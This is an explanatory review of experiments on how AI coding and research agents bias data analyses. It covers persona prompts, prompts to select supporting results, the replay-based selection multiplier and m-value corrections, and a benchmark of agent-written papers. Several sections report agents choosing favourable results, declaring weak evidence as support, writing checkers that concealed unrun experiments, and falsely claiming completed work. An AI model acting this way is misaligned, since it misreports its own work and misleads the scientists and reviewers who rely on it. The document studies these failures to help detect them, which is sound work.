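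| Does the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index? | 5,912 participants in a microbiome project | Believer and sceptic |

Each agent was a copy of Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Its instructions contained a short paragraph describing a scientist with one of the two beliefs, followed by a request to analyse the data rigorously. No prompt included a request for a particular result, but the immigration personas, besides stating a belief, included instructions to approach the analysis from that perspective and to "trust your own judgment about which findings are most credible and important".

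The agent then fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, looking at the results of each round before planning the next. At the end, it picked one of its 100 models as its main finding. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents for each persona on each question, which produced 160 reported findings from about 16,000 models. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

On all four questions, agents with opposing personas reported different results in line with their assigned beliefs. For immigration, the average estimates of the two groups differed by 0.020. The corresponding gap among 42 human teams was 0.028, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. The gap in z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) was much larger for the agents, at 5.7 compared with 0.6 for the humans. A z-statistic beyond about 2 in either direction usually counts as statistically significant.

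The researchers also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years to make a version of the data with no real effect in it. The two groups still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008. That gap can only have come from how the agents analysed the data and what they chose to report.

The 72% figure is less well supported than the finding that personas matter. Miao and colleagues classified the human teams by how strongly they believed the hypothesis, whereas Borjas and Breznau classified them by their views on immigration law. The agents' gap would be about 24% of Borjas and Breznau's adjusted gap of 0.085, and Auspurg and Brüderl doubt that the human effect exists. The comparison between agents avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the personas.

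Engzell's objection does not explain the result either. In one variation, Miao and colleagues fixed the measures of immigration and welfare support in advance, and the personas still produced similar gaps. The gaps were also similar when they replaced Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4.

### How the gap grew

In the first round, agents with opposing personas obtained nearly identical results on all four questions. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds, as they saw results and decided what to try next. The gap widened again when each agent chose its main finding, which was closer to its assigned belief than the average result of its tenth-round models. Both stages added substantially to the gap on every question.

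Two agents' notes show how this can happen without any obvious misconduct. Each agent ran a simple regression and found that more immigration was associated with slightly less support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated this as consistent evidence for the effect. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimate and planned to adjust for them. Adjusting is reasonable, but the agent decided to do it after seeing a result that conflicted with its persona.

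The agents also favoured measures that tended to give results matching their position on immigration. Models that used the stock of immigrants mostly gave negative results, while those that used the flow were more likely to give positive ones. The odds that a pro-immigration agent used a flow measure were 2.2 times those for an anti-immigration agent.

Miao and colleagues then pooled the models from both personas and from a neutral one. Of the 4,392 models that passed review, 71% gave a negative estimate and the rest a positive one, so an agent looking for either answer could find it among them. The researchers use this collection to calculate an "m-value", a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the possible analyses.

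A statistical model given only the analytic choices predicted fairly well whether an estimate would be positive, ranking a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one 92% of the time. That figure may be too high, because the test split individual models at random, so closely related models from the same agent could appear in both the training and test data. Even so, the result contrasts with the human study, where the coded choices explained very little.

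### What reviewers saw when they passed these analyses

The persona results cover only analyses that passed a review for major errors. Before the review, an AI agent checked the script behind each reported finding and, where necessary, fixed how the script calculated statistical uncertainty. An AI reviewer, Codex with GPT-5.4, passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%).

Three reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field judged each analysis in a random sample of 40. They did not know that an AI agent had produced the analyses. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 analyses (78%), and on average a reviewer passed 69%.

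The AI and human reviewers received the same material: the research question, a description of the dataset and a structured summary of one specification. The summary listed the outcome, exposure, sample, control variables, model and method for calculating standard errors. The example summaries that Miao and colleagues published contain no estimate or p-value. The reviewers did not receive the code or the other 99 models.

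The reviewers were instructed to pass any analysis that "a competent applied researcher could defend", even if they would have chosen differently. The pass rates therefore show that most of the specifications looked defensible. They don't measure how well reviewers detect selective reporting, since nobody asked the reviewers to look for it or gave them the material to find it. A journal referee would at least see the result, and might become suspicious if it were extreme.

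The human reviewers also often disagreed with one another. Their agreement score was 0.30, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, but a reviewer that passed every analysis would have matched it on 31. The AI reviewer's 86% therefore adds little to the human evidence.

Miao and colleagues compared two opposing personas using a pass-or-fail grade and found no significant difference in pass rates. This is compatible with the lower scores that blind reviewers gave to both pro- and anti-immigration human teams. Those reviewers graded designs on a scale, and the clearest difference was between the moderate teams and the others.

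### When the prompt changes the conclusion but not the estimates

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, got a different result on the same immigration question. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each, partly to test whether AI makes research more uniform. Scientists who rely on the same few models might all run the same analysis.

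The agents' methods varied. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex 359, compared with 342 from a random sample of 20 human teams. None of the agents' models matched a human one on all 174 coded decisions. But the agents were more uniform than humans in some ways. They rarely included Eastern European countries, for example, and Codex's models resembled one another much more than the human teams' did.

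The researchers then tested two kinds of biased prompt. One began by telling the agent it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The other told it to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to that hypothesis. The table shows in how many runs the agent concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
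|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Instruction to select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief barely changed either agent's average estimate, which moved from −0.008 to −0.007 for both, slightly away from the assigned belief. The small increases in supportive conclusions could easily be due to chance.

The instruction to select supporting results had a large effect on Claude Code's conclusions but little effect on its estimates. The share of estimates that were negative and significant rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. In one run, Claude Code counted p = 0.10 as support. In another, it decided after seeing the results that 16 of 18 effects in the expected direction were enough.

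Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules, such as a requirement that four of six estimates be negative and significant. Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because the number of Claude Code plans with an explicit rule fell only from 11 to eight, while supportive conclusions rose from two to 18. At least six of the eight runs with a rule must have concluded in favour of the hypothesis. Only two of the 20 final conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, which suggests that many runs wrote a rule and then ignored it.

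A reviewer who had the full table of estimates, rather than only the conclusion, could notice that the estimates did not support it.

Neither company's agent is consistently more resistant to such instructions. In the same group's earlier rerun experiment, a similar instruction made Codex worse at recognising impossible tasks and had little effect on Claude Code. In this experiment, which used newer models and a different task, the instruction changed Claude Code's behaviour instead.

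### Why the two experiments differ

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
| Belief in the prompt | Two opposing beliefs, with a reminder before every round | One belief, compared with a neutral prompt |
| When the agent chose its models | Over ten rounds, after seeing earlier results | In a written plan, before any analysis |
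| Estimates compared | The one that each agent chose to report | All those that each run produced |

The freedom to search probably matters most. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had to write a plan before running anything, follow it and avoid tuning the results. Miao and colleagues' agents could react to nine rounds of results and then discard 99 models out of 100. In the first round, before these agents had seen any estimates, their personas made almost no difference either. Both experiments fit the idea that a belief has little effect on estimates until an agent can see results and choose among them.

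The prompts also differed in strength. Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, which should produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with none. They began each round with the instruction to "recall your perspective on this research question". They cite two studies from February 2026 in which explicit prompting led agents to inflate estimates, but directional framing alone had only modest effects.

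The model may have contributed, since Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are newer than the models in the persona experiment. But Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with models from two companies, so a quirk of Sonnet 4.6 is an unlikely explanation. Nobody has yet varied the model, the prompt and the freedom to search one at a time, so their separate effects are uncertain.

The human benchmark is also uncertain. Alizadeh and colleagues express the human teams' estimates in standard deviations, while Miao and colleagues treat estimates from the same public project as percentage points of support. If the scales differ, the 72% figure is not a valid comparison.

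The two experiments show that agents can produce these biases under particular instructions, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. A scientist may never mention a belief, or may reveal one by asking an agent to "look again" whenever a result is disappointing, and few would ask for exactly 100 models. Estimating how common these biases are would require records of real requests.

### Choices made before the statistical analysis

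An agent can also affect the result when it creates the data. In the kidney study, it might use a language model to read doctors' notes and label each patient as having kidney trouble or not. Using a different model or prompt can change the label a patient gets.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies and had 18 language models produce 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared each conclusion with the one reached using human labels.

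Unlike the immigration studies, this design has a reference answer, although human labels can be wrong too. The best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models for about half. The most common error was missing a real effect. The error rate approached 70% when the p-value was close to 0.05, as it is for the kidney result.

These were accidental errors from reasonable settings. Baumann and colleagues also examined what a dishonest researcher could achieve by trying the available models with a few rewordings of the prompt and keeping the most convenient combination. When there was no true effect, at least one combination produced a significant result for 94% of hypotheses. When there was a true effect, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in 68%.

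The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so the 31% may be too high for current ones. More capable models made fewer errors, but every model the researchers tested made some.

A reviewer with the labelled data and the analysis code could reproduce the regression exactly and still miss the problem, because the selection happened before the labelled data file existed. Human labels provide a partial check. With only 100 human labels and no AI labels, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers combined human and AI labels without a statistical correction. The corrections that Baumann and colleagues tested reduced false positives to the intended level but made the analysis miss many more real effects.

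## Replaying an AI agent to measure how it selects results

An AI agent can repeat a search from scratch, unlike a human analyst, who remembers what she found the last time. The underlying model retains nothing between sessions, so anyone who restores the original folder and prompt can run the agent again as if for the first time. They can also change the data before the new run to see whether the agent still picks the same analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues use such replays to estimate how strongly an agent's choice depended on the results, without needing the log of the original search.

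### The selection multiplier

The method ignores how the agent reasons. It treats the agent as a rule that takes in a prompt, a dataset and some randomness, and returns one analysis. The randomness is included because a language model can respond differently to the same input. An analysis means a statistical model and the hypothesis it tests. In the kidney study, the model is the regression for patients over 65 with a seven-day window, and the hypothesis is that the drug makes no difference. The agent also saves a script that computes the p-value of this analysis on any dataset with the same columns.

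If the agent chooses this analysis more often when its p-value is small, a reported p-value of 0.03 overstates the evidence. The corrected p-value accounts for this by considering only the datasets on which the agent would report this analysis. It is the share of those datasets that would give a p-value at least as small as the reported one if the drug had no effect.

The calculation requires the reported p-value u and two rates. The first rate, a₁, is how often the agent chooses the analysis on datasets where the analysis gives a p-value of u or lower. The second, a₀, is how often the agent chooses it on the remaining datasets.

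corrected p = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

Dividing the corrected p-value by the reported one gives the *selection multiplier*, λ:

λ = Pr(agent chooses the analysis | its p-value is u or lower) / Pr(agent chooses the analysis)

A multiplier of 1 means the agent's choice did not depend on how favourable the result was, so the p-value needs no correction. For the earlier example agent, which reports an analysis with probability 1 − p, the multiplier is 2 − p, so a p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.0975.

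### A worked example with invented counts

To check the kidney result, somebody with access to the hospital records would do the following:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the patients, each a tenth of the size of the full dataset, and run the agent's saved script on each. This takes little computing. Put the subsamples with p-values of 0.03 or lower in a "favourable" group and the rest in an "unfavourable" group.
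2. Run a fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt, on 200 subsamples from each group.
3. Have each copy write down the model and hypothesis it chose. Only then show it the original agent's description and ask whether the two match.
4. Count the matches in each group and put the two rates into the formula.

Suppose the agent chooses the original analysis again on 60 of the 200 favourable subsamples (30%) and 20 of the 200 unfavourable ones (10%). In 10,000 datasets where the drug has no effect, about 300 would give a p-value of 0.03 or lower, and the agent would report the analysis on 90 of them. It would also report the analysis on 970 of the other 9,700. The p-value would therefore be 0.03 or lower in 90 of the 1,060 reported analyses, or 8.5%. The corrected p-value is 0.085, which is no longer significant.

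The table shows how the answer changes with the number of matches in the unfavourable group.

| Matches in favourable group | Matches in unfavourable group | Multiplier | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| 60 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 2.8 | 0.085 |
| 60 of 200 | 1 of 200 | 22 | 0.65 |
| 60 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 33 | 1.00 |

A few more or fewer matches can change the result a lot, so Gunsilius and colleagues also calculate a confidence band. They call a finding significant only if the upper end of the band is below 0.05.

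The subsamples have to look like real data. The usual bootstrap draws patients with replacement, so some appear more than once, and an agent that inspects the file might react to the duplicates. In early experiments, agents noticed that the sample size in the documentation did not match the data and spent part of the analysis trying to reconcile the two. The researchers therefore draw each patient at most once and update the documentation to match. They also keep the subsamples small, because a large one would share most of the quirks that made the analysis attractive in the full dataset.

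### What has to be true for the correction to work

The proof applies to large datasets and many replays, and it requires several conditions, including that the subsampled units be independent of one another. Patients may be independent, but in a survey of many countries the researcher has to subsample whole countries. The method does not cover time series or maps.

The agent must also choose the analysis reasonably often. A prompt such as "find me something interesting" may lead to a different analysis every time, which leaves no matches to count.

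The hardest condition to check is that the agent's preference for favourable results is about as strong in a small dataset as in the full one. A pattern that influences the agent's choices in 48,000 patient records may be too faint for it to detect in 4,800. The replays would then measure the wrong behaviour, and running more of them would not correct the error.

Finally, the method assumes that the script is correct and that the agent describes its analysis accurately, an assumption the paper calls "Trust your agent". A replay therefore corrects only for selective reporting. If the kidney script mixes up units of creatinine, a replay can correct the p-value for selection and still leave the unit error in place.

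### Trials in which nothing worked

To test the method, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 randomised trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and health, six and 12 months after the programme. The programme had no effect on any outcome. In the prompt, they encouraged the agent to explore the data and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study".

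The share of reports whose main finding was significant ranged from 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna. Unsuitable statistical tests do not explain these shares. When the researchers took scripts that agents had written for the same task and ran them on new data with no effect, only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant, about as many as a valid test should give.

The researchers tested the correction only on GPT-6-Luna. With 640 replays per dataset, it reduced the share of significant findings from 98% to 5.1% (five of 99 datasets). With so few datasets, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%. In 19 of the 99 cases, no replay chose the original analysis, so the method could not estimate anything and treated the finding as not significant. These cases account for part of the reduction.

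Two other tests support the result. In one, the researchers replaced the agent with a simple program that had a known bias toward small p-values, so they could calculate the exact correction. With 100 replays in each group, the method gave the same verdict as the exact correction 98% of the time. In the other, they gave GPT-6-Luna real data from three published economics studies, but with the treatment shuffled or invented so that it could have no effect. The agent reported a significant result in 97% of 102 datasets, and the correction reduced this to 5.9%.

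The corrected test also misses some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, while the corrected test gave a significant result 49% of the time. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%.

### Minimum wages and immigration

Gunsilius and colleagues then applied the method to a famous question in economics, how raising the minimum wage affects employment. In 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and David Card and Alan Krueger compared employment at 410 fast-food restaurants there and in neighbouring Pennsylvania, before and after the rise. Gunsilius's team gave GPT-6-Luna the same data and asked for the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses it could justify. The agent reported that the rise had increased employment by about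 three full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant (p = 0.025).

The researchers replayed the agent on 3,000 subsamples of 150 restaurants. It chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable cases and 7.2% of the unfavourable ones, a multiplier of 1.72. The corrected p-value is 0.043, with an upper bound of 0.052, so the finding narrowly fails the test. The agents chose each measure of employment at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result. But AI reviewers judged 99.5% of the replayed analyses methodologically sound, so a reviewer who checked the methods would have learned almost nothing about the selection.

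On the same task, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose its original analysis about 90% of the time, whether or not the result was favourable, so its multiplier was 1.00. In 97% of its replays, it declined to lead with the most compelling result. This caution did not carry over to the simulated trials, where 74% of Sonnet's main findings were significant although nothing had an effect. A multiplier therefore applies to one agent doing one task, and reviewers should not treat it as a general rating of the model.

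The other application used the survey data on immigration and support for welfare. GPT-6-Luna received a prompt, written as if by a pro-immigration think tank, to "lead with the most compelling finding". The agent ran the same regression on six survey questions and picked the one about help for the unemployed because it had "the clearest negative estimate". A larger immigrant population was associated with lower support (p = 0.012), the opposite of what the think tank would have liked.

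While working, the agent described its other regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but the replays suggest that the results did influence its choice. It chose the analysis again on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples but only 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, a multiplier of 2.42. After correction for this selection, the p-value is 0.030, with an upper bound below 0.05, so the finding remains significant.

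The theory assumes that each subsample is a small fraction of the full data. In both applications, however, each subsample contained more than a third of the restaurants or countries, so the corrected values are less certain than their confidence bands indicate.

### Why the agents' own corrections were not enough

Agents often correct their p-values for multiple testing without being asked. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. It is valid if somebody fixes the list of tests before seeing the data, but an agent counts the tests it ran, and it would have run others if the data had looked different.

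In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and applied a related method, the Holm correction, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In its replays, the count ranged from 6 to 194. At least a quarter of the replays reported an analysis that was not among the original 26, so the list was too short for a valid correction. Even with this short list, the Holm correction left little evidence for the finding, whereas the replay method gave a corrected p-value of 0.053.

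Agents were also inconsistent about correcting their results and about telling readers. The table covers the simulated trials with no effect.

| Agent | Main finding significant | Significant findings that the agent corrected | Corrected p-value given in the report's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 100% | 7% |
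| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 96% | 10% |

Agents never returned the corrected p-value for their main finding. But the two Claude models acknowledged, in the openings of most of their reports of significant results, that the finding failed a correction or could be due to chance. The 54–98% range therefore describes the headline p-values and overstates how often reading the full report would mislead someone.

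The agents' corrections can also discard true findings. In 49 simulated trials with a real effect, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis each time. After its own corrections, where it made them, 30 of the 49 findings remained significant. With a correction based on how often the agent reports that analysis when there is no effect, 39 remained significant.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues take the opposite approach. They keep the data fixed and vary the analysis, to see how unusual a reported result is among the results that other analysts could have obtained. Their measure, the *m-value*, is

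m = 2 × the smaller of Pr(T ≤ t) and Pr(T ≥ t)

where t is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a pool of defensible ones. If 20 of 1,000 defensible kidney analyses found a risk at least as high as the reported one, m would be 2 × 20/1,000, or 0.04. A p-value measures how much a result could vary if researchers drew new patients and kept the analysis the same. An m-value measures how much it could vary if they kept the patients and changed the analysis.

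The researchers build the pool with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, the pool consists of the 4,392 models from the persona experiment that passed review, including those the agents tried but did not report. The 60 agent runs that produced it cost about $100, and researchers can use the pool to assess any claim about the same question and data.

The central 95% of the pool had z-statistics from −5.3 (a strongly significant negative effect) to 2.9 (a significant positive one). Miao and colleagues compared the pool with 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the human results had been random draws from the pool, 5% of them would have been in its most extreme 5%, but 13.5% were. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the humans' were in that extreme 5%, compared with 17% of the agents'.

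Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, but the agents' pool of analyses may also be too narrow. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, and a human result can look extreme because the agents overlooked a reasonable method. The 897 analyses are also not independent, since the average team contributed 21. The classification changed little when the researchers rebuilt the pool with a second agent, Codex, with 93% of the human analyses staying on the same side of the 0.05 threshold.

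An unusual result is not necessarily wrong, since it may come from the only analysis that handled the creatinine units correctly.

The m-value also depends on which agents are in the pool. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with extreme anti-immigration views would make strongly negative results look more ordinary, even if the data and the reported analysis stayed the same. Personas may also no longer produce a wide range of results. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran the persona experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents again tended to report results that matched their personas, but with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in its persona's direction. They also found that the data file released with the original experiment assigned some respondents to the wrong country, but the results were similar after they rebuilt the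 file.

### What each method asks of a reviewer

| | Corrected p-value | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How often would the p-value be this small when the agent reports this analysis, if there is no effect? | How unusual is this result among defensible analyses of the same data? |
| What varies between runs | The data | The analysis |
| Agent | The original model, with the same version, tools and settings | Any capable agent |
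| Prompt | The original prompt, unchanged | New prompts that represent different views |
| Data | The full dataset | The full dataset |
| Agent runs in the published tests | 240 to 3,000 per finding | 60 per question |

The two methods can give different impressions of the same finding. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an m-value of 0.23 for the think tank's result, which makes it unremarkable, but the replays showed that the agent had favoured that analysis when it was significant. The agent could pick a convenient result that was not unusual because most of the alternatives also indicated lower support.

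Replaying the agent is usually more expensive. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 640 replays would cost about $1,100 and 3,000 would cost about $5,000, although prices depend on the model and the task. A referee without access to the hospital records can't use either method, but the hospital group could use both and report the results.

Replay also stops working if the agent is no longer available. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company told developers on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 from its API on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. Anthropic had given users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the same notice in September. Peer review can easily take longer. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the downsides of retiring models. The company has committed to keeping the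 models' weights, but that helps a reviewer only if outsiders can still run the models.

A newer model is a poor substitute in a replay because different agents can have different multipliers on the same task, as the minimum-wage study showed. Researchers who expect others to check their work could use a model that anyone can download and keep. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers justify their choice of model and identify how it could threaten their conclusions. A reviewer can calculate an m-value without the original agent, and Miao and colleagues calculated theirs for human work. But a pool built with a different model may give a different value, so the reviewer has to state which model they used.

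A replay can also miss selection by the researcher. Suppose the researcher saw a disappointing 30-day result and told the kidney agent to try a shorter window. Replaying only the original prompt would leave out that decision. If the reviewer included the later instruction, every copy of the agent would try a shorter window, even on subsamples where the 30-day result looked good. The agent's choice would seem stable, and the multiplier could be close to 1 even though the researcher had selected the result. The same thing can happen if the researcher runs the agent five times and keeps the best report. The m-value can still show that the final result is unusual regardless of how the researcher reached it, but not who selected it or why.

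Neither method protects against a mistake that all the runs share. If every copy of the agent drops patients who had no earlier blood test, the replays may agree perfectly and give a multiplier of 1. If every run in the pool makes the same mistake, the biased result would look typical and have a reassuringly large m-value. Using models from several companies helps only if some of them avoid the mistake.

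## What the full records of AI research agents show

A replay can estimate how an agent tends to choose its results, but checking whether a particular paper accurately describes the work behind it requires keeping the agent's files and comparing them with the paper. In 2026, several research groups did this for agents working on machine learning, physics and chip design.

### Fifteen open problems and 135 papers

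The largest comparison is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark developed with ten scientists, most of them from US Department of Energy national laboratories. The scientists proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. One follow-up is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Nobody knows the answers to these problems, so the scientists' conditions take the place of an answer key.

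Nine AI agents attempted all 15 problems. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a full statement of the conditions, including the rules of conduct. One rule was that numbers in the agent's own paper had to trace to an entry in the logs. The agents had internet access and no time limit, and could return to unfinished work for up to five rounds. They then submitted a paper with its code and logs.

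Lee and colleagues graded each submission on three conditions:

- *Integrity* means that the paper is free of fabricated or unverifiable claims.
- *Completeness* means that the agent delivered everything the task required.
- *Sufficiency* means that the work meets the scientist's own standard of success.

An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded every submission four times, and a check counted as passed only if the judge passed it at least three times. To meet a condition, a submission had to pass every check under it. Each paper had about 18 integrity checks, and one false statement was enough to fail.

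None of the 135 submissions met all three conditions. Only 21 passed on integrity, one on completeness and none on sufficiency. The agents differed widely:

| Agent | Papers that passed on integrity, of 15 | Average share of integrity checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% |
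| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% |

The strict grading explains only some of the failures. If passing had required only 90% of the integrity checks, Astra would have passed on 13 papers and Sol and Opus 5.5 on nine each, but the other six agents would still have passed on none.

Among the 114 papers that failed on integrity, 90 did not match their own code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 falsely claimed that the agent had completed some work. Many had more than one of these faults. Only two presented hard-coded values as if the agent had computed them.

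The researchers also read the records of 64 runs by hand, and in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of expected runs from the launch script instead of the plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments had never started. The agent relied on this checker in later reviews.

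Other agents saw that their results fell short and wrote the paper anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its new method had missed a required target and did worse than the baseline on all three additional materials. It then stopped improving the method and checked that its records were complete. Its paper fell short of the scientist's standard, but the agent disclosed both problems.

In 128 of the 135 submissions, required files or records, such as a time-stamped plan written before the evaluation, were missing or inadequate.

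These results depend heavily on the judge. To test it, Lee and colleagues gave the original scientists anonymised papers by three of the agents and asked whether each paper had met its goal. The judge's verdicts matched all 41 of their judgments. This supports the finding on sufficiency, but Lee and colleagues did not ask the scientists to search the agents' files for integrity problems. The judge was also the same model as the best-scoring agent.

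### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined the files from this benchmark to see what the integrity failures were, starting with the judge's written reasons. Checks on whether the paper matched the code failed 52% of the time, and checks on whether numbers could be traced failed 38%, while checks for hard-coded values failed only 1%. In typical failures, an agent claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs contained 320, or ten repeats of an experiment when it had run nine.

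The researchers then examined 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 had the right source in the agent's files, 47 appeared in the files only as the value of something else, and six did not appear in any usable source. The 47 make up 89% of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 81% after a correction for how the team drew the sample.

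The labels are fairly reliable. A second annotator labelled 48 of the numbers without seeing the first annotator's labels, and the two agreed on 94% of them. That figure comes after the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the team's written rules. Both annotators belonged to the research team.

The misattributed numbers came from many places:

| What the agent reported | What the number was in its files |
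|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for its own method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for its own method | The result of the baseline method |
| An average over three repeats | The result of a single repeat |
| A 1.57-fold increase in the number of quantum gates | The time one step took, 1.57 seconds |
| A result of 0.1000 | A setting in a configuration file |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the files alone do not prove that any of the six missing numbers were fabricated. Some came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them. For a few, the annotators found no candidate source.

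### What "fabrication" covers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues dispute commentators' description of the benchmark's integrity failures as fabrication. They argue that most of the unsupported numbers were real but misattributed, which needs a different remedy. An agent that inserts numbers directly from its result files, instead of retyping them, would avoid most of the errors they found, while better detection of invented numbers would do little about them.

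This is a good argument about numbers, but fabrication also includes reporting work that never happened. The judge found false claims of completed work in 68 papers, half of the total. If an agent reports running an experiment ten times but ran it nine times, it invented the tenth run, even if every number in the paper comes from the other nine. The four-in-five figure therefore doesn't mean that four in five integrity failures are misattributions.

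Other studies count fabricated and invalidated results together. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, which found "fabricated or invalidated results" in roughly 80% of its coding-agent tasks. Readers cannot tell from that percentage how often the agents invented something.

The distinction may matter little to someone who relies on the paper, because a baseline's score presented as the new method's score is as misleading as an invented one.

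### How the claim-to-evidence checker works

Finding a number in the agent's files does not show that it is correct, because research agents write thousands of numbers and many values occur more than once. In one agent's files, 0.1000 occurred 24 times. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly changed the numbers in the papers, so that they were certainly wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched a number in the files.

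Their checker also compares the words around each number. It works without a language model, so it always gives the same answer:

1. It collects every number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It also collects the words around the number, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table.
2. It collects the numbers in the agent's result files, along with their labels. It ignores the agent's code and prose, because a number in those is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
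3. For each number in the paper, it finds the entries that round to the same value.
4. It scores each match by how many words the two contexts share.
5. It repeats the scoring for up to ten nearby values. For 0.4583, these range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If a wrong value does just as well, the match could easily be a coincidence.

The score is

score = shared words / √(distinct words in either context × words in the paper's context)

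The checker certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the best score of every nearby value. One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The agent's files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38, so the checker certified the number. The best match for 0.1000 was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify 0.1000.

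In the kidney study, the checker would skip the p-value of 0.03 because it has only one significant digit. Similar labels could also cause it to accept a wrong number. Suppose the agent reports a risk ratio of 1.21 for patients over 65 after 30 days, but the number comes from the seven-day analysis. If the paper's context is "risk, ratio, over-65s, 30, days" and the file's label is "risk, ratio, over-65s, 7, days", the two share four of six distinct words. The score is 4/√(6 × 5), or 0.73, far above the threshold. The checker would certify the wrong number unless one of the nearby values also appeared under a label that matched at least as well.

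Mistakes of this kind were uncommon in the hand-labelled sample. Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, 78 had the right source, a precision of 92%. But it certified only about 23% of the numbers in the submissions the team had set aside for testing. An estimated 57% of the uncertified numbers in those submissions were also traceable. The checker often missed them because they appeared in sentences or tables crowded with similar figures. A reviewer can therefore accept most certified numbers, but a number without certification is not necessarily false.

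Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence that the human annotators had seen. It recognised 95% of the supported numbers, more than the checker did, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. Among the numbers that the team had not used for tuning, the model and the checker agreed in accepting 52, of which 51 were supported.

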